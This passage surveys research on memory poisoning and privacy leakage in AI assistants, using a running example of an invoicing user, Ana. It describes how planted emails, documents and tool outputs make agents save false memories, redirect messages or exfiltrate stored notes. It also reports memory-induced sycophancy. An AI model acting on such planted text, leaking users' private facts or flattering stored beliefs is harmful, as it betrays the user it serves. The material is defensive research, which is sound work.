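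The 60–89% in the last column is one of the study's main figures, but the abstract and introduction describe it differently. The abstract describes it as the share of retrieved memories that led to the attacker's intended action, and the introduction as the share of saved memories that later sessions retrieved. The results support the abstract, because retrieval in these tests was 94–98%. Both descriptions omit that the figure applies to later requests related to the false memory. When the request was unrelated, the agents acted on the memory in only 6–17% of cases, even with the memory in their context.

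Pulipaka and colleagues also report the success of the whole attack when a separate model chose which memories to load. For related requests, it was 41–74% for false memories aimed at replies and 3–66% for those aimed at actions. For unrelated requests, it was at most 1% and 5%. These ranges are best treated as approximate. For GPT-5.4 and memories aimed at actions, multiplying the average rates gives

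$$0.97 \times 0.98 \times 0.83 \approx 79\%,$$

which is well above the reported maximum of 66%. Rounding can't explain a gap that large.

The researchers then tried some of their successful attacks on the products' own websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi saved it in 22. Because the researchers had chosen attacks that already worked, these results show that the attacks carry over to real products, but not that Claude saves 96% of all false memories.

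When an attack fails, the user may never find out. In the tests aimed at actions, Sonnet openly refused in 61% of the cases where it saved nothing. The other models did so in 2–15% of such cases and usually just answered the user's question. So a supplier could try several emails before Ana had reason to be suspicious.

### When the next request fits the note

An attacker can also plant information that the user is almost certain to need. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an attack called GhostWriter that arrives in an ordinary-looking business email or calendar invitation. In one example, the attacker sends an email saying that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

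The researchers tested 16 such scenarios on agents with five memory systems: A-MEM, Mem0, Letta, MemoryOS and ExpeL. They ran each system with four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) and repeated every scenario five times. Each agent's memory already contained the emails and appointments of a simulated working week.

On average, the agents stored the false information in about 98% of cases and acted on it in about 60%. Torres and colleagues describe the 60% figure as activation after retrieval. If it excludes cases where the search missed the note, the success rate for all attempts is somewhat lower. The difference would be small for the agents using GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, because they retrieved the note about 94% of the time.

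ExpeL was the least vulnerable system, with activation rates of 28% to 63% depending on the model. It stores past tasks as examples to learn from, and the researchers think this makes the model less likely to treat a memory as an authoritative fact. But ExpeL followed an ordinary prompt injection from an existing benchmark 92% of the time, while the same injection almost always failed with A-MEM, Mem0 and Letta. An agent that resists one kind of planted text can therefore still be very vulnerable to another.

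In each scenario, the researchers gave the agent one later task, chosen to match the false note. The 60% figure is therefore the chance that the note works when a later request matches it. MemoryDojo's rates cover all later tasks, including those unrelated to the planted instruction.

### When the agent can also see the true value

False information can be much less effective when an assistant also has the true information. In a student project, a fictional finance assistant had its user's profile and true memories about the user, and in roughly half the tests it also had some entries from the user's account records. A small model, trained by trial and error to attack the assistant, planted false corrections, such as a rent of $1,480 instead of $1,850.

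In 600 tests, the false note was among the five retrieved memories 96.5% of the time, but the assistant gave the false value in only 53 tests (8.8%). The attack worked in 24% of tests about the user's pay and 19% of those about the rent amount, but never in those about a subscription price or a budget goal.

It is less clear how much the account records helped. The attack succeeded in 6.8% of tests when the records had some entries and 10.7% when they had none, a difference that could be due to chance. In a smaller comparison, the assistant used the false value in five of 18 cases when consulting its tools was optional and in one of 18 when it was required. This suggests that agents should be required to look facts up, but 18 cases are very few, and the assistant ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model.

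Even a perfect ledger might not protect Ana from the supplier. The assistant can compare a false rent with the true one, but nothing in the accounts contradicts the note about copying invoices, because few firms keep a list of who shouldn't receive their invoices.

### Why the rates differ so much

The choice of later tasks accounts for a large part of the spread. In MemoryDojo's mixed-domain trajectories without the added history, attacks with A-MEM succeeded in 22% of later tasks in the domain they targeted but only 3.5% of the others. A-MEM still retrieved the text for 66% of tasks in other domains, compared with 82% in the target domain. The agent acted on it in only 5% of those retrievals, compared with 27% in the target domain, since an instruction about bank transfers, for example, is hard to fit into a hotel booking.

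Ana's assistant handles mostly invoices, so almost every request is related to the supplier's note. The higher rates for related requests are a better guide to her risk than an average over mixed tasks. If her assistant loads its whole memory store every time, as many chat assistants do, the retrieval step offers no protection.

A low save rate may only mean that the attack was poorly written. When Pulipaka and colleagues put false memories meant to influence GPT-5.5's replies inside a fabricated user review, the model saved 4.2% of them. With the optimised text, it saved 99.8%. The model and the kind of false memory were the same in both tests, so a builder who saw only the first result would have greatly underestimated the risk.

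The software that writes memories can matter as much as the assistant, and in some products it is a separate model. In Pulipaka and colleagues' version, this model received the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so it could save a false claim only if the reply contained it. The researchers gave the same conversations to five memory-writing models. Across six assistants, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved 24% of the false memories and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite saved 64%.

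Returning fewer search results also makes false memories less likely to be retrieved, but only those aimed at replies. In stores of 40 to 60 memories, an unrelated request retrieved a false memory of this kind 34–44% of the time when the search returned 15 results, and 3–6% of the time when it returned five. False memories aimed at actions were retrieved 98–99% of the time with either number of results. Their wording resembles the operational requests people make to agents, so they rank highly even when the task is different.

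Models respond differently to the same retrieved text. In tests with Letta and an optimised text, GLM-5.3-Flash had that text in its context for every later task but carried out the attack in 15% of them. GPT-5.6 Luna had it for 72% and carried out the attack in 46%. But Yang and colleagues had optimised the text against Luna, so an attacker who optimised it against GLM might succeed considerably more often.

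## How stored context leaks

Ana's customers learned something they shouldn't have from her note about her surgery, even though the note was accurate, she had supplied it herself, and nobody had broken into the memory store to read it. The theory of contextual integrity explains why this counts as a leak.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Each setting in which people share information, such as a clinic, a workplace or a friendship, has its own norms about what is appropriate to reveal and where the information may go next. Privacy is intact as long as both kinds of norm are followed. A doctor may discuss a patient's drinking with a specialist, for example, but not with the patient's employer.

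Later versions of the theory describe a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information and the terms on which it is shared. In the cover letters, the assistant sent health information about Ana to her customers, although she had mentioned the surgery only to explain a change of schedule. Sending the same sentence to Tom, the colleague covering for her, would probably have been fine. A rule that marked surgery as private would get the second case wrong.

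A remembered fact has leaked when it reaches a person or task that the norms of its original setting don't allow. This definition is hard to apply to assistants because people haven't yet settled the norms for them. Some users would want an assistant to remember their diabetes when they ask for a restaurant recommendation, and others would find that intrusive.

### A fact from one part of life appears in another

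The cover letters are examples of the simplest kind of leak, in which the assistant has a fact in its context while writing to somebody and includes it in the message. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models do this. It uses ten invented people, each with about 147 stored facts on matters such as health, money, housing and divorce, and about 46 writing tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. For each task, the model received all the person's facts, in the format ChatGPT used for its memories in September 2025, and wrote a message to a named recipient.

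GPT-5 labeled which facts belonged in which message. It judged every pairing several times in three roles, ranging from someone who guards their privacy closely to someone who hardly cares, and the researchers kept only the pairings on which every verdict agreed. This left about 7 facts that a typical message needed and 84 that it had to leave out. The test therefore avoids cases where privacy norms are disputed, but it still relies on GPT-5's judgment of which cases are clear.

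The violation rate is the share of a person's facts that, across five attempts at every task, the model revealed at least once in a message where they didn't belong. Completeness is the share of necessary facts that the model included.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
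| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The 69% doesn't mean that 69% of messages contained a leak. If a fact has probability $p$ of appearing in any one message, its chance of appearing at least once in $n$ messages is $1-(1-p)^n$. A typical fact was out of place in about 26 tasks, which makes 130 messages over five attempts. If the chances were equal and independent, a probability of 0.9% would be enough:

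$$1 - (1 - 0.009)^{130} \approx 69\%.$$

With 84 facts to leave out of each message, that rate would mean about three misplaced facts for every four messages.

GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. Running every prompt five times raised the total to the 25.1% in the table, because the model leaked different facts on different runs. For someone who sends each message once, the leakage is closer to 9.6%, but a tester who runs each prompt once will miss most of what the model could reveal.

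The models usually chose the right subject but included too much detail about it. In messages to a university's financial aid office, GPT-5 gave 82% of the necessary financial facts and leaked 14% of the unnecessary ones. Stranger errors included telling a landlord that the applicant's nursing licence had been suspended and giving a benefits coordinator the case number of a divorce.

*CIMemories* covers messages to other people. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka and colleagues studied replies to the user, where a misplaced memory can spoil an answer even if no outsider sees it. They tested cross-domain leakage with 200 questions, each paired with about ten memories, some from an unrelated part of the user's life. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%. GPT-5.2 failed in 4% of cases and a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B in 91%. Memories of education and formative experiences leaked most,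 appearing in answers to 61% of the health questions they were paired with.

The researchers made these cases hard on purpose, using an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. People then checked the cases for realism. A model also failed a case if even one of its three answers was bad, so the failure rate for single answers was lower, between 22% and 53% for the median model. When the researchers shuffled the memories at random among the cases, failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12. These lower rates are probably a better guide to everyday use.

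Another 200 cases tested memory-induced sycophancy, in which a stored belief leads the model to agree with the user when the question calls for a neutral answer. Suppose Ana's assistant has noted that she thinks late payers are dishonest. If she asks whether a customer's excuse is plausible, the assistant may well say it isn't. The median failure rate was 97.8%, and even GPT-5.2 failed in 59% of cases. Here a note has again influenced a task to which it was irrelevant, though this isn't a leak in the everyday sense because nobody else learns anything.

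The last 100 cases tested whether models used memories that would help. GPT-4o had a low leakage rate of 13%, but it failed 53% of these cases. Claude Opus 4.5 failed only 2% of them with a leakage rate of 18%, so a model can limit leakage without ignoring useful memories.

Training can make a model more or less likely to leak stored context. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it add stored details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to judge which details suit which setting. After 48 tasks from CIMemories, it had leaked fewer than 5% of the facts, compared with about 26% for the same model without the training. Builders who fine-tune a model for some other purpose should therefore test it for leaks again afterwards.

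### Storing less, filtering and grouping

The simplest remedy is to keep fewer facts. Mireshghallah and colleagues held the number of useful facts constant and gradually added facts that GPT-5 should withhold. Leaks rose steadily, while completeness stayed the same.

Stricter privacy instructions reduced GPT-5's violations, but they also made its answers less complete because the model wrote less. Letting a model reason before answering worked better. Of two versions of Qwen-3 30B, the reasoning version leaked less and included almost as many of the necessary facts.

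Software can also choose which memories the model sees, or arrange them differently. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model sort the memories under headings such as health, employment and finance. The assistant still received every memory, but in grouped lists instead of one long list. The table compares this with the filters in both studies, using averages over several models on PersistBench cases.

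| Remedy | Study | Cross-domain leakage | Failure to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict similarity filter (threshold 0.6) | Pulipaka and colleagues | 50% → 0% | 20% → 97% |
| Looser similarity filter (threshold 0.5) | Hannoon and colleagues | 56% → 24% | 23% → 71% |
| A second model picks the memories | Pulipaka and colleagues | 50% → 31% | 19% → 27% |
| Eleven fixed headings | Hannoon and colleagues | 56% → 51% | 23% → 24% |
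| Headings the sorting model can add to | Hannoon and colleagues | 56% → 47% | 23% → 21% |

The similarity filters drop any memory whose wording is too different from the question's. They stop leaks mainly by removing nearly everything, including what the user needs. Of the remedies in the table, only flexible headings improved both columns, but almost half the cases still failed and sycophancy stayed at about 95%. The tests used at most 16 memories per question, and sorting several hundred would probably be harder.

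A stricter design keeps a separate store for each purpose and loads only the one for the current job. Ana's assistant would then never have her medical notes in its context while it wrote to customers. However, a useful note may be in a store that isn't loaded. Hannoon and colleagues found that grouping worked worst for memories that spanned several domains. Ana's fourth note spans two, her invoices and her health. The assistant would have to split it, putting the delay in the invoicing store and either putting the surgery in a personal store or not storing it at all.

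Notes separated by purpose can still reach the wrong person, because Tom and the customers are both part of the invoicing work but shouldn't learn the same things. Each note can carry a list of permitted recipients, so that the software removes any note the current recipient isn't allowed to see before the model starts writing. This is safer than instructing the model to keep a note private, because the model can't repeat a note it never received. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes such an audience boundary, independent of the model in use, and *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) applies authorisation throughout a memory's life.

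Filtering notes by recipient is complicated because an assistant often loads its notes when the session opens, before anyone knows whom it will write to. The software would then have to draft each message in a fresh context containing only the notes its recipient may see. This requires more model calls, and someone has to decide what each recipient may know.

### Harmless notes that add up

All these remedies work only if someone can tell which notes are sensitive. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to keep Thursday at six free for "Harbour". In another session she asks about parking near 40 Mill Road for Harbour. Weeks later, the assistant summarises a local newsletter that lists Harbour, at 40 Mill Road, as a support group for people with gambling problems. Ana's connection to gambling appears only when notes from different sessions are combined. A customer then asks to meet on Thursday evening,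 and the assistant replies that Ana will be at her gambling support group.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, call this cross-session inference. They are a different group from the one behind MemoryDojo. If $\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_n$ are the records of the sessions and $R$ is the sensitive connection, then

$$(\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_n) \Rightarrow R, \qquad \text{but} \qquad \tau_i \not\Rightarrow R \ \text{ for every } i.$$

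The MemJoin benchmark has 288 invented cases in which clues spread over four or five sessions together reveal a secret. Each case ends with an ordinary task that doesn't require connecting the clues, such as asking a landlord to change a payment date. Three models checked every case. All three had to agree that no single session revealed the secret, and at least two had to find it in the full history.

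Six memory systems each passed up to five notes to Qwen3.5-9B, which also had a short instruction not to volunteer private facts. A case counted as a disclosure only if at least two of three answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date. By this strict standard, the model disclosed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. It did so in 22.9% of cases with the full history and in none with no history.

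Memory systems leaked less than raw transcripts, partly because they lost information. LangMem had the lowest leak rate, and it delivered all three details to the model in only 60% of trials. A-Mem had the highest rate and delivered all three every time. In 15 of the 40 cases where the model disclosed the secret using A-Mem, it hadn't done so when it read the full history, so selecting and rewriting notes can also make a connection easier to see.

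Disclosure depended on how the notes connected. In one test, the researchers took names and identifiers that appeared in several notes and replaced them with a different label in each note. In the 207 cases where the service, place and date were all still visible, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT. A scan for sensitive words would have given the same result before and after the change.

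This makes the problem hard to catch when a note is saved. "Keep Thursday free for Harbour" is harmless at that point, and the newsletter that explains it may arrive a month later. Yang and colleagues therefore tested remedies that act after notes are saved.

| Remedy | A-Mem: disclosed | A-Mem: tasks completed | MemGPT: disclosed | MemGPT: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% | 11.1% | 18.1% |
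| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.2% | 20.2% | 5.9% | 20.9% |
| Masking personal details | 0% | 5.2% | 0% | 7.0% |
| Removing shared names and identifiers | 5.6% | 19.2% | 1.4% | 20.6% |
| Retrieving only one note | 0% | 13.2% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Second model edits the answer | 0% | 27.8% | 0.3% | 28.1% |

Task completion was low throughout. Editing the answer appears to improve completion because some tasks counted as complete only if the answer also left out unrelated personal details. Editing brought no such gain on tasks that depended on content alone. The editing model also received a description of what each task permitted, and a real assistant would need a source for that description. Removing shared names had a hidden drawback too, since the model refused more requests and gave less helpful answers on content tasks.

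Editing the answer still looks like the best of these options, if the operator can specify what each recipient may know. Keeping Ana's calendar, travel questions and reading in separate stores would also help, because the three notes about Harbour would rarely appear in the same context.

### What a reply gives away without mentioning it

CIMemories and MemJoin count a leak only when the text reveals the fact. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) asked whether a reply can leak something it never mentions, and framed the question as a guessing game.

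1. One side, the challenger, gives a model some private context. It might or might not include a certain fact, such as a pregnancy.
2. The attacker sends the model $k$ permitted requests, none of which asks for the fact, and reads the replies.
3. The attacker guesses whether the fact was there.

Before the game, the attacker practises on the same public model. They write contexts of their own, half with the fact and half without, and learn how the replies differ. Let $b$ be 1 if the fact is present and 0 if it isn't, and let $r_i$ be the reply to request $p_i$. The best guess is the value that makes the observed replies most likely:

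$$\hat{b} = \arg\max_{b \in \{0,1\}} \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(r_i \mid p_i, b).$$

A secret in a model's context can change even its innocent replies. Suppose a model is told to keep the number 47 secret, and someone asks it for random two-digit numbers. If it avoids 47 and picks evenly among the rest, the omission will be noticeable, because any given number has a 99.996% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 truly random picks from 100 numbers. Real models' picks are also uneven for other reasons, so the attacker has to study the particular model.

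The researchers tested eight commercial models with secret numbers of different lengths. All eight refused to reveal the numbers when asked directly. But trained decoders used replies to harmless requests to recover every two-digit secret held by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of Opus's four-digit secrets. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast showed no detectable leakage for secrets of four or more digits.

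Firmer confidentiality instructions could increase leakage. The decoder got about 5% of Opus's digits right when the instruction was brief, which is no better than chance, and 64% when the policy was long and emphatic. When the context contained several numbers of the same length, the decoder could recover only the one the model was told to protect. Gemini, however, leaked about equally under every wording.

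This danger is narrower than it seems from the figures. The most revealing requests were for lists of numbers of the right length, while open-ended writing revealed almost nothing, so nobody is likely to work out Ana's bank PIN from her cover letters. An attacker also has to know the length of the secret and which model is in use.

Memories are a more realistic target. Fairoze and colleagues used one profile and the writing tasks from CIMemories to train a small model to guess which of 15 facts Claude Opus 4.6 had in its context. It detected 64% of the facts that were present and wrongly reported 32% of those that were absent. If half the facts were present, about 66% of its guesses would be right, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For a rare illness, most of its positive guesses would be wrong. A model that only looked for explicit mentions detected 8% of the facts that were present and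 wrongly reported 2% of those that were absent.

Some of that difference may come from hints that an attentive person would also notice, since the comparison model checked only for explicit statements. One profile is also very little evidence. Still, a reply that passes a text check can reveal something about the model's context, so a violation rate based on such checks is a lower limit on leakage.

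No filter on the wording can fix this completely. The researchers also showed that an attacker who can inject instructions could get an agent to reveal a Social Security number in disguised form. The dependable remedy is to keep the secret out of the context. If Ana's assistant needs to make a payment, for example, the payment software can hold the card number and the model can refer to it as "the company card".

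### Getting the store out by asking

An attacker may want to extract the stored notes themselves. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) introduced MEXTRA, an attack on agents that save past requests and reuse them as examples. The attacker is an ordinary user who words questions so that the agent retrieves other people's requests and repeats them. Telling the agent to repeat its whole context tends to fail, because the records are buried among other material and some agents finish with an action instead of a written answer. The attacker therefore has to ask specifically for the stored records, in a way that suits how the agent delivers its results. The paper found that the attack worked well and that the amount leaked depended strongly on how the builder had set up the memory.

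In the MINJA attack on shared stores, one user plants records for another to retrieve. MEXTRA does the reverse, retrieving records that other users' sessions left in the store. Giving each user a separate store blocks both attacks. The software has to enforce this separation when it searches, because a model that has already received one user's notes can't be relied on to keep them from another.

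Separate stores don't help if the attacker gets the user's own agent to search them. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) considers an attacker who publishes a useful-looking tool for agents to call. The tool's output contains instructions to look up the user's memories and include them in the next call. The lookup request comes from the right user's agent, so it passes the identity check. A poisoned note can have the same effect in later sessions, as the instructions planted in ChatGPT's memory and in Unit 42's travel assistant did.

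In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested this kind of risk on real products. They created accounts for two invented people, each with about 83 personal facts, and talked to five assistants as those people. Only Gemini would send emails on its own. When given prompts designed to draw out stored facts, it put the requested fact into an email to an outsider 31.9% of the time, even though nobody had mentioned the fact in that session. Across all attempts, 71% of the facts leaked at least once, including a home address, an immigration status and details of a miscarriage. Identifiers such as passport numbers were better protected, at 10%. The researchers call this a proof of concept, and they wrote the prompts themselves, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary emails.

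Someone with access to the account, such as a partner or a colleague, can also ask for stored details. An assistant may still have a detail that it refuses to reveal. Copilot denied having a user's date of birth when Jarin and colleagues asked for it, then revealed it in response to a different kind of prompt. Replika, a companion chatbot, withheld health details when they asked directly but used them every time a task called for them.

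The protection has to apply where information leaves the system. A tool that checks the weather needs only a place name, so the software can refuse to pass it anything else. For emails, the software can compare the draft with the stored notes and the recipients each note allows. Limiting how many notes a session may retrieve would also reduce how much one successful attack can collect. But a tool that books medical appointments needs medical details, so checking the kind of information it receives won't distinguish an honest request from a hostile one.

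### Staff, courts and authorities

Some people can read stored context without tricking anybody. The operator's engineers usually have access to the database, and OpenAI's staff review some conversations about threats to others. If Ana's firm runs the assistant, her note about surgery is in her employer's records even if no customer ever hears of it, and it may say more than she would have told her manager.

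Courts can also order a company to keep data that its users have deleted. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The order affected most personal ChatGPT accounts, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or developers with zero-retention agreements.

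District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection that June. The parties later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September, and Wang approved the agreement on 9 October 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and continue preserving those of certain accounts that the news organisations had identified. In a separate dispute, Wang ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

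Under contextual integrity, not every such disclosure is a violation, because legal proceedings have their own norms and a judge may reasonably decide that a fair trial needs the evidence. But people who deleted a chat did so understanding that it would soon be gone, and they weren't parties to the case that changed those terms. The order concerned conversation logs, not memory notes specifically, but its reasoning didn't depend on that difference, and a list of short statements about a person is much easier to search than years of chat.

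Users can't easily tell what such a search would find. Jarin and colleagues deleted the chat history in their test accounts, then compared what each assistant's memory page displayed with what the assistant could still report when asked about each fact. ChatGPT's page displayed about 40% of the personal facts, but the assistant had retained about 81%. Gemini and Copilot displayed none after ordinary conversations, although each had retained over a third. Some facts were still recoverable after the researchers had deleted everything they could.

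Filtering the model's output doesn't help here, because the reader reads the records directly. Keeping the store on the firm's own computers only changes who receives the court order. Encryption with a key that only the user holds would keep out the operator's staff, but the software has to decrypt a note before a model can use it. Developers with no-retention agreements were better protected in the OpenAI case, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

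An assistant that needs a memory can't go quite that far, but a manager or a court reading the shortened version of Ana's fourth note, without the surgery, would learn nothing about her health. If the firm archives the original conversations, though, it still has a record of the surgery and has to decide how long that record is worth keeping.

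## Checking a memory before it is stored

Ana's fourth note is safer if it doesn't mention the surgery, and that detail is easiest to remove before the assistant saves the note. This is also the best time to block the supplier's instruction about copying invoices, because the email it came from is still available. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, found that existing work barely treats validation between a write and live memory as a stage. Most of the 87 works it counted under this stage validate notes only implicitly, by filtering them at retrieval.

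A system could run seven checks on a note, starting with the one that takes the least effort. It would limit the note to fixed fields, record its source, refuse instructions from outsiders, look for conflicts with existing notes, compare the note with an official record, set it aside if it is doubtful and, as a last resort, ask the user.

### Fixed fields and recorded sources

An invoicing assistant needs to remember only a few kinds of information. Its designer could give it a form with fields for the approval threshold, each customer's requirements and temporary schedule changes, and let it save nothing else. The threshold field accepts only an amount in euros, so nobody can add an instruction to it, and there is no field for recording Ana's surgery. Dash and colleagues recommend narrow write policies like this as the simplest first defence.

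A form can't detect a false value in the right field. If an email gets the assistant to enter €50,000 as Ana's threshold, the form accepts it. The form also has no field for information its designer didn't foresee, so that information is lost. This is a minor problem for an assistant that only handles invoices, but a serious one for a general assistant.

Next, the surrounding software records where the note came from. The software should do this because it can distinguish the text Ana typed from the text that arrived by email, and the model may not be able to. But a model can write one note from several texts. A cautious system would list every source in the context at the time, but then a harmless remark Ana made while reading her email would carry the same warning as the supplier's sentence.

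*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), a defence against memory poisoning, adds a signature to each note. The software uses a secret key to compute the signature from the note's content, session and time, and at retrieval it ignores any note without a valid one. In tests on questions about company policy, this cut the success rate of attacks that inserted notes directly into the database from 93–100% to zero. It would not stop Ana's supplier, because her own assistant saves the sentence and the software signs it. When the hostile note had a valid signature, attacks still succeeded in 93–100% of cases. Changing the key also invalidates every older note.

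If a note's source is recorded, a second model can check whether the conversation supports the note, but the model's approval is weak evidence that it does. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tested this check on 391 notes, 78 of which the conversation contradicted or didn't support. A Qwen model that saw a wide stretch of the history accepted 90% of the valid notes but also 81% of the bad ones. A more structured version of the check still accepted 77% of the bad notes.

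### Filters for instructions

The third check rejects notes that contain instructions for the assistant, unless they came from the user. Without this exception, it would reject Ana's €5,000 rule, which is an instruction.

Prompt-injection filters seem suited to checking memories before they are stored. Dash and colleagues tested four of them on the attacks in MPBench and on harmless text. They divided the attacks into those with visible signs, such as commands and repeated claims, and those without, such as plausible false facts and invented past successes.

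| Filter | Caught: visible signs | Caught: no visible signs | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| CommandSans | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PromptArmor | 84% | 43% | 1% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48% | 47% | 5% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 73% | 43% | 9% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74% | 42% | 3% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to look for injections, did best, catching 68% of all the attacks. Its 43% catch rate on attacks written as plausible facts is more relevant, because an attacker who knows about the filter can choose to send only those. Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks helped it catch more of the attacks written as plausible facts, but slightly fewer of the obvious ones.

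In one of Dash and colleagues' examples of a plausible false fact, a network document describes re-entering one's password at a certain address as standard procedure. A genuine document could contain the same sentence with a different address.

Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap with their GhostWriter emails. PromptArmor, running on a GPT model, caught 85% of the texts that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. DataFilter caught no texts of either kind.

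A designer can also tell the assistant itself not to save anything that outside text asks it to save. Pulipaka and colleagues tested three versions of this defence in their study of sleeper memories. The first was a plain rule in the assistant's instructions. The second was a rule that an automated search had improved by testing it against attacks. The third combined the plain rule with markers that the software put around outside text. The researchers then adapted the attack by repeating the search for a good attack text with access to the defended prompt. The table gives the share of false memories about users that each assistant saved under the original attack and under the adapted one.

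| Model | No defence | Plain rule | Improved rule | Markers and plain rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 97% → 93% | 0% → 3% | 16% → 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 95% → 90% | 1% → 15% | 2% → 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 21% → 7% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95% | 87% → 99% | 6% → 65% | 3% → 3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96% | 89% → 97% | 0.4% → 25% | 68% → 56% |

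The best defence differs by model. The improved rule protects GPT-5.4 well but fails on Kimi once the attacker adapts, while markers protect Kimi but do little for DeepSeek. For DeepSeek with the improved rule after adaptation, the paper reports 21.8% in its text but 25.2% in its results table. A builder who changes models therefore has to test the defence again.

In several cells the adapted attack did worse than the original. That only means the search failed to find a better text, and a real attacker would use whichever version worked. The zeros don't rule out successful attacks either, since no successes in 500 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, and a different attack could do better.

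The rules interfered little with normal use, since the assistants still saved memories when users directly asked them to. Pulipaka and colleagues also had models scan documents for hostile passages before the assistant read them, and the best scanner scored above 0.96 out of 1 at locating those passages. However, the passages in this study were written to make an assistant save something, so the result is little evidence of how well a scanner would find false facts that come with no such request.

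### Conflicts with notes already stored

Comparing each new note with the existing ones takes little computation and can reveal contradictions. If Ana's store contains a threshold of €5,000, a new note giving €50,000 should attract attention. But the comparison can't catch the first false note on a subject, such as the supplier's claim about copies, which nothing in Ana's store contradicts. True changes also look like conflicts, for example when a customer moves. If the false note arrived first, the true one will look like the error.

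A-MemGuard, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2025, checks memories when the agent retrieves them, so it can catch ones that earlier checks let through. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), it retrieves several related memories, works out separately what line of reasoning each leads to, and treats disagreement as a sign of an attack. It then stores a lesson about any attack it detects, to guide later decisions.

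If four records of past tasks lead the agent to send an invoice only to the customer, and a fifth leads it to add the supplier, the fifth stands out. The method needs more than one record to compare, so *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that adapted A-MemGuard to its own memory design, had to skip the check when there was only one. Torres and colleagues argue that the approach doesn't suit stores of plain facts, which have no comparable lines of reasoning.

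*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant few records but fails when an attacker plants many forged records that agree with each other, because the forgeries become the consensus.

### Notes that are harmless one at a time

Suppose the supplier sends three emails. The first says that the firm keeps a second copy of its invoices, the second says that an outside archive holds these copies, and the third gives the archive's address. The assistant could store each as a note that looks harmless by itself, but together the notes could make it send invoices to the supplier.

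In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested attacks of this kind, as well as single hostile notes and notes that cause harm only when a certain task comes up. They ran their benchmark of 1,227 hand-checked cases on ten models. The table shows how often the agent gave the attacker's intended response.

| Defence | Single hostile note | Harmful in combination | Harmful after a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
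| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Consistency check before saving | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| A model judges each note before saving | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Less weight for unreliable sources at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Filter for unusual notes | 41% | 20% | 54% |
| Several defences together | 4% | 12% | 14% |

None of these defences noticeably reduced accuracy in the absence of an attack, which stayed at about 94%. A standard filter not shown in the table, which rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, cut it to 61%.

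The consistency check cut successful attacks by 89% for single notes, but by only 56% for combinations and 64% for triggered notes. Gao and colleagues explain that a filter examining one note at a time can't detect harm that appears only later. This is convincing for combinations, because when the agent retrieved all the planted fragments despite the defences, 84% of cases led to the attacker's response.

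The explanation fits triggered notes less well. The model that judged each note removed 75% of the successes with triggered notes, about the same as for single notes (73%). The paper's example of a triggered note tells the agent to send a blind copy of every month-end financial report to an outside address. The instruction looks suspicious when it arrives, and a system that refuses outsiders' instructions should reject it whatever the trigger is.

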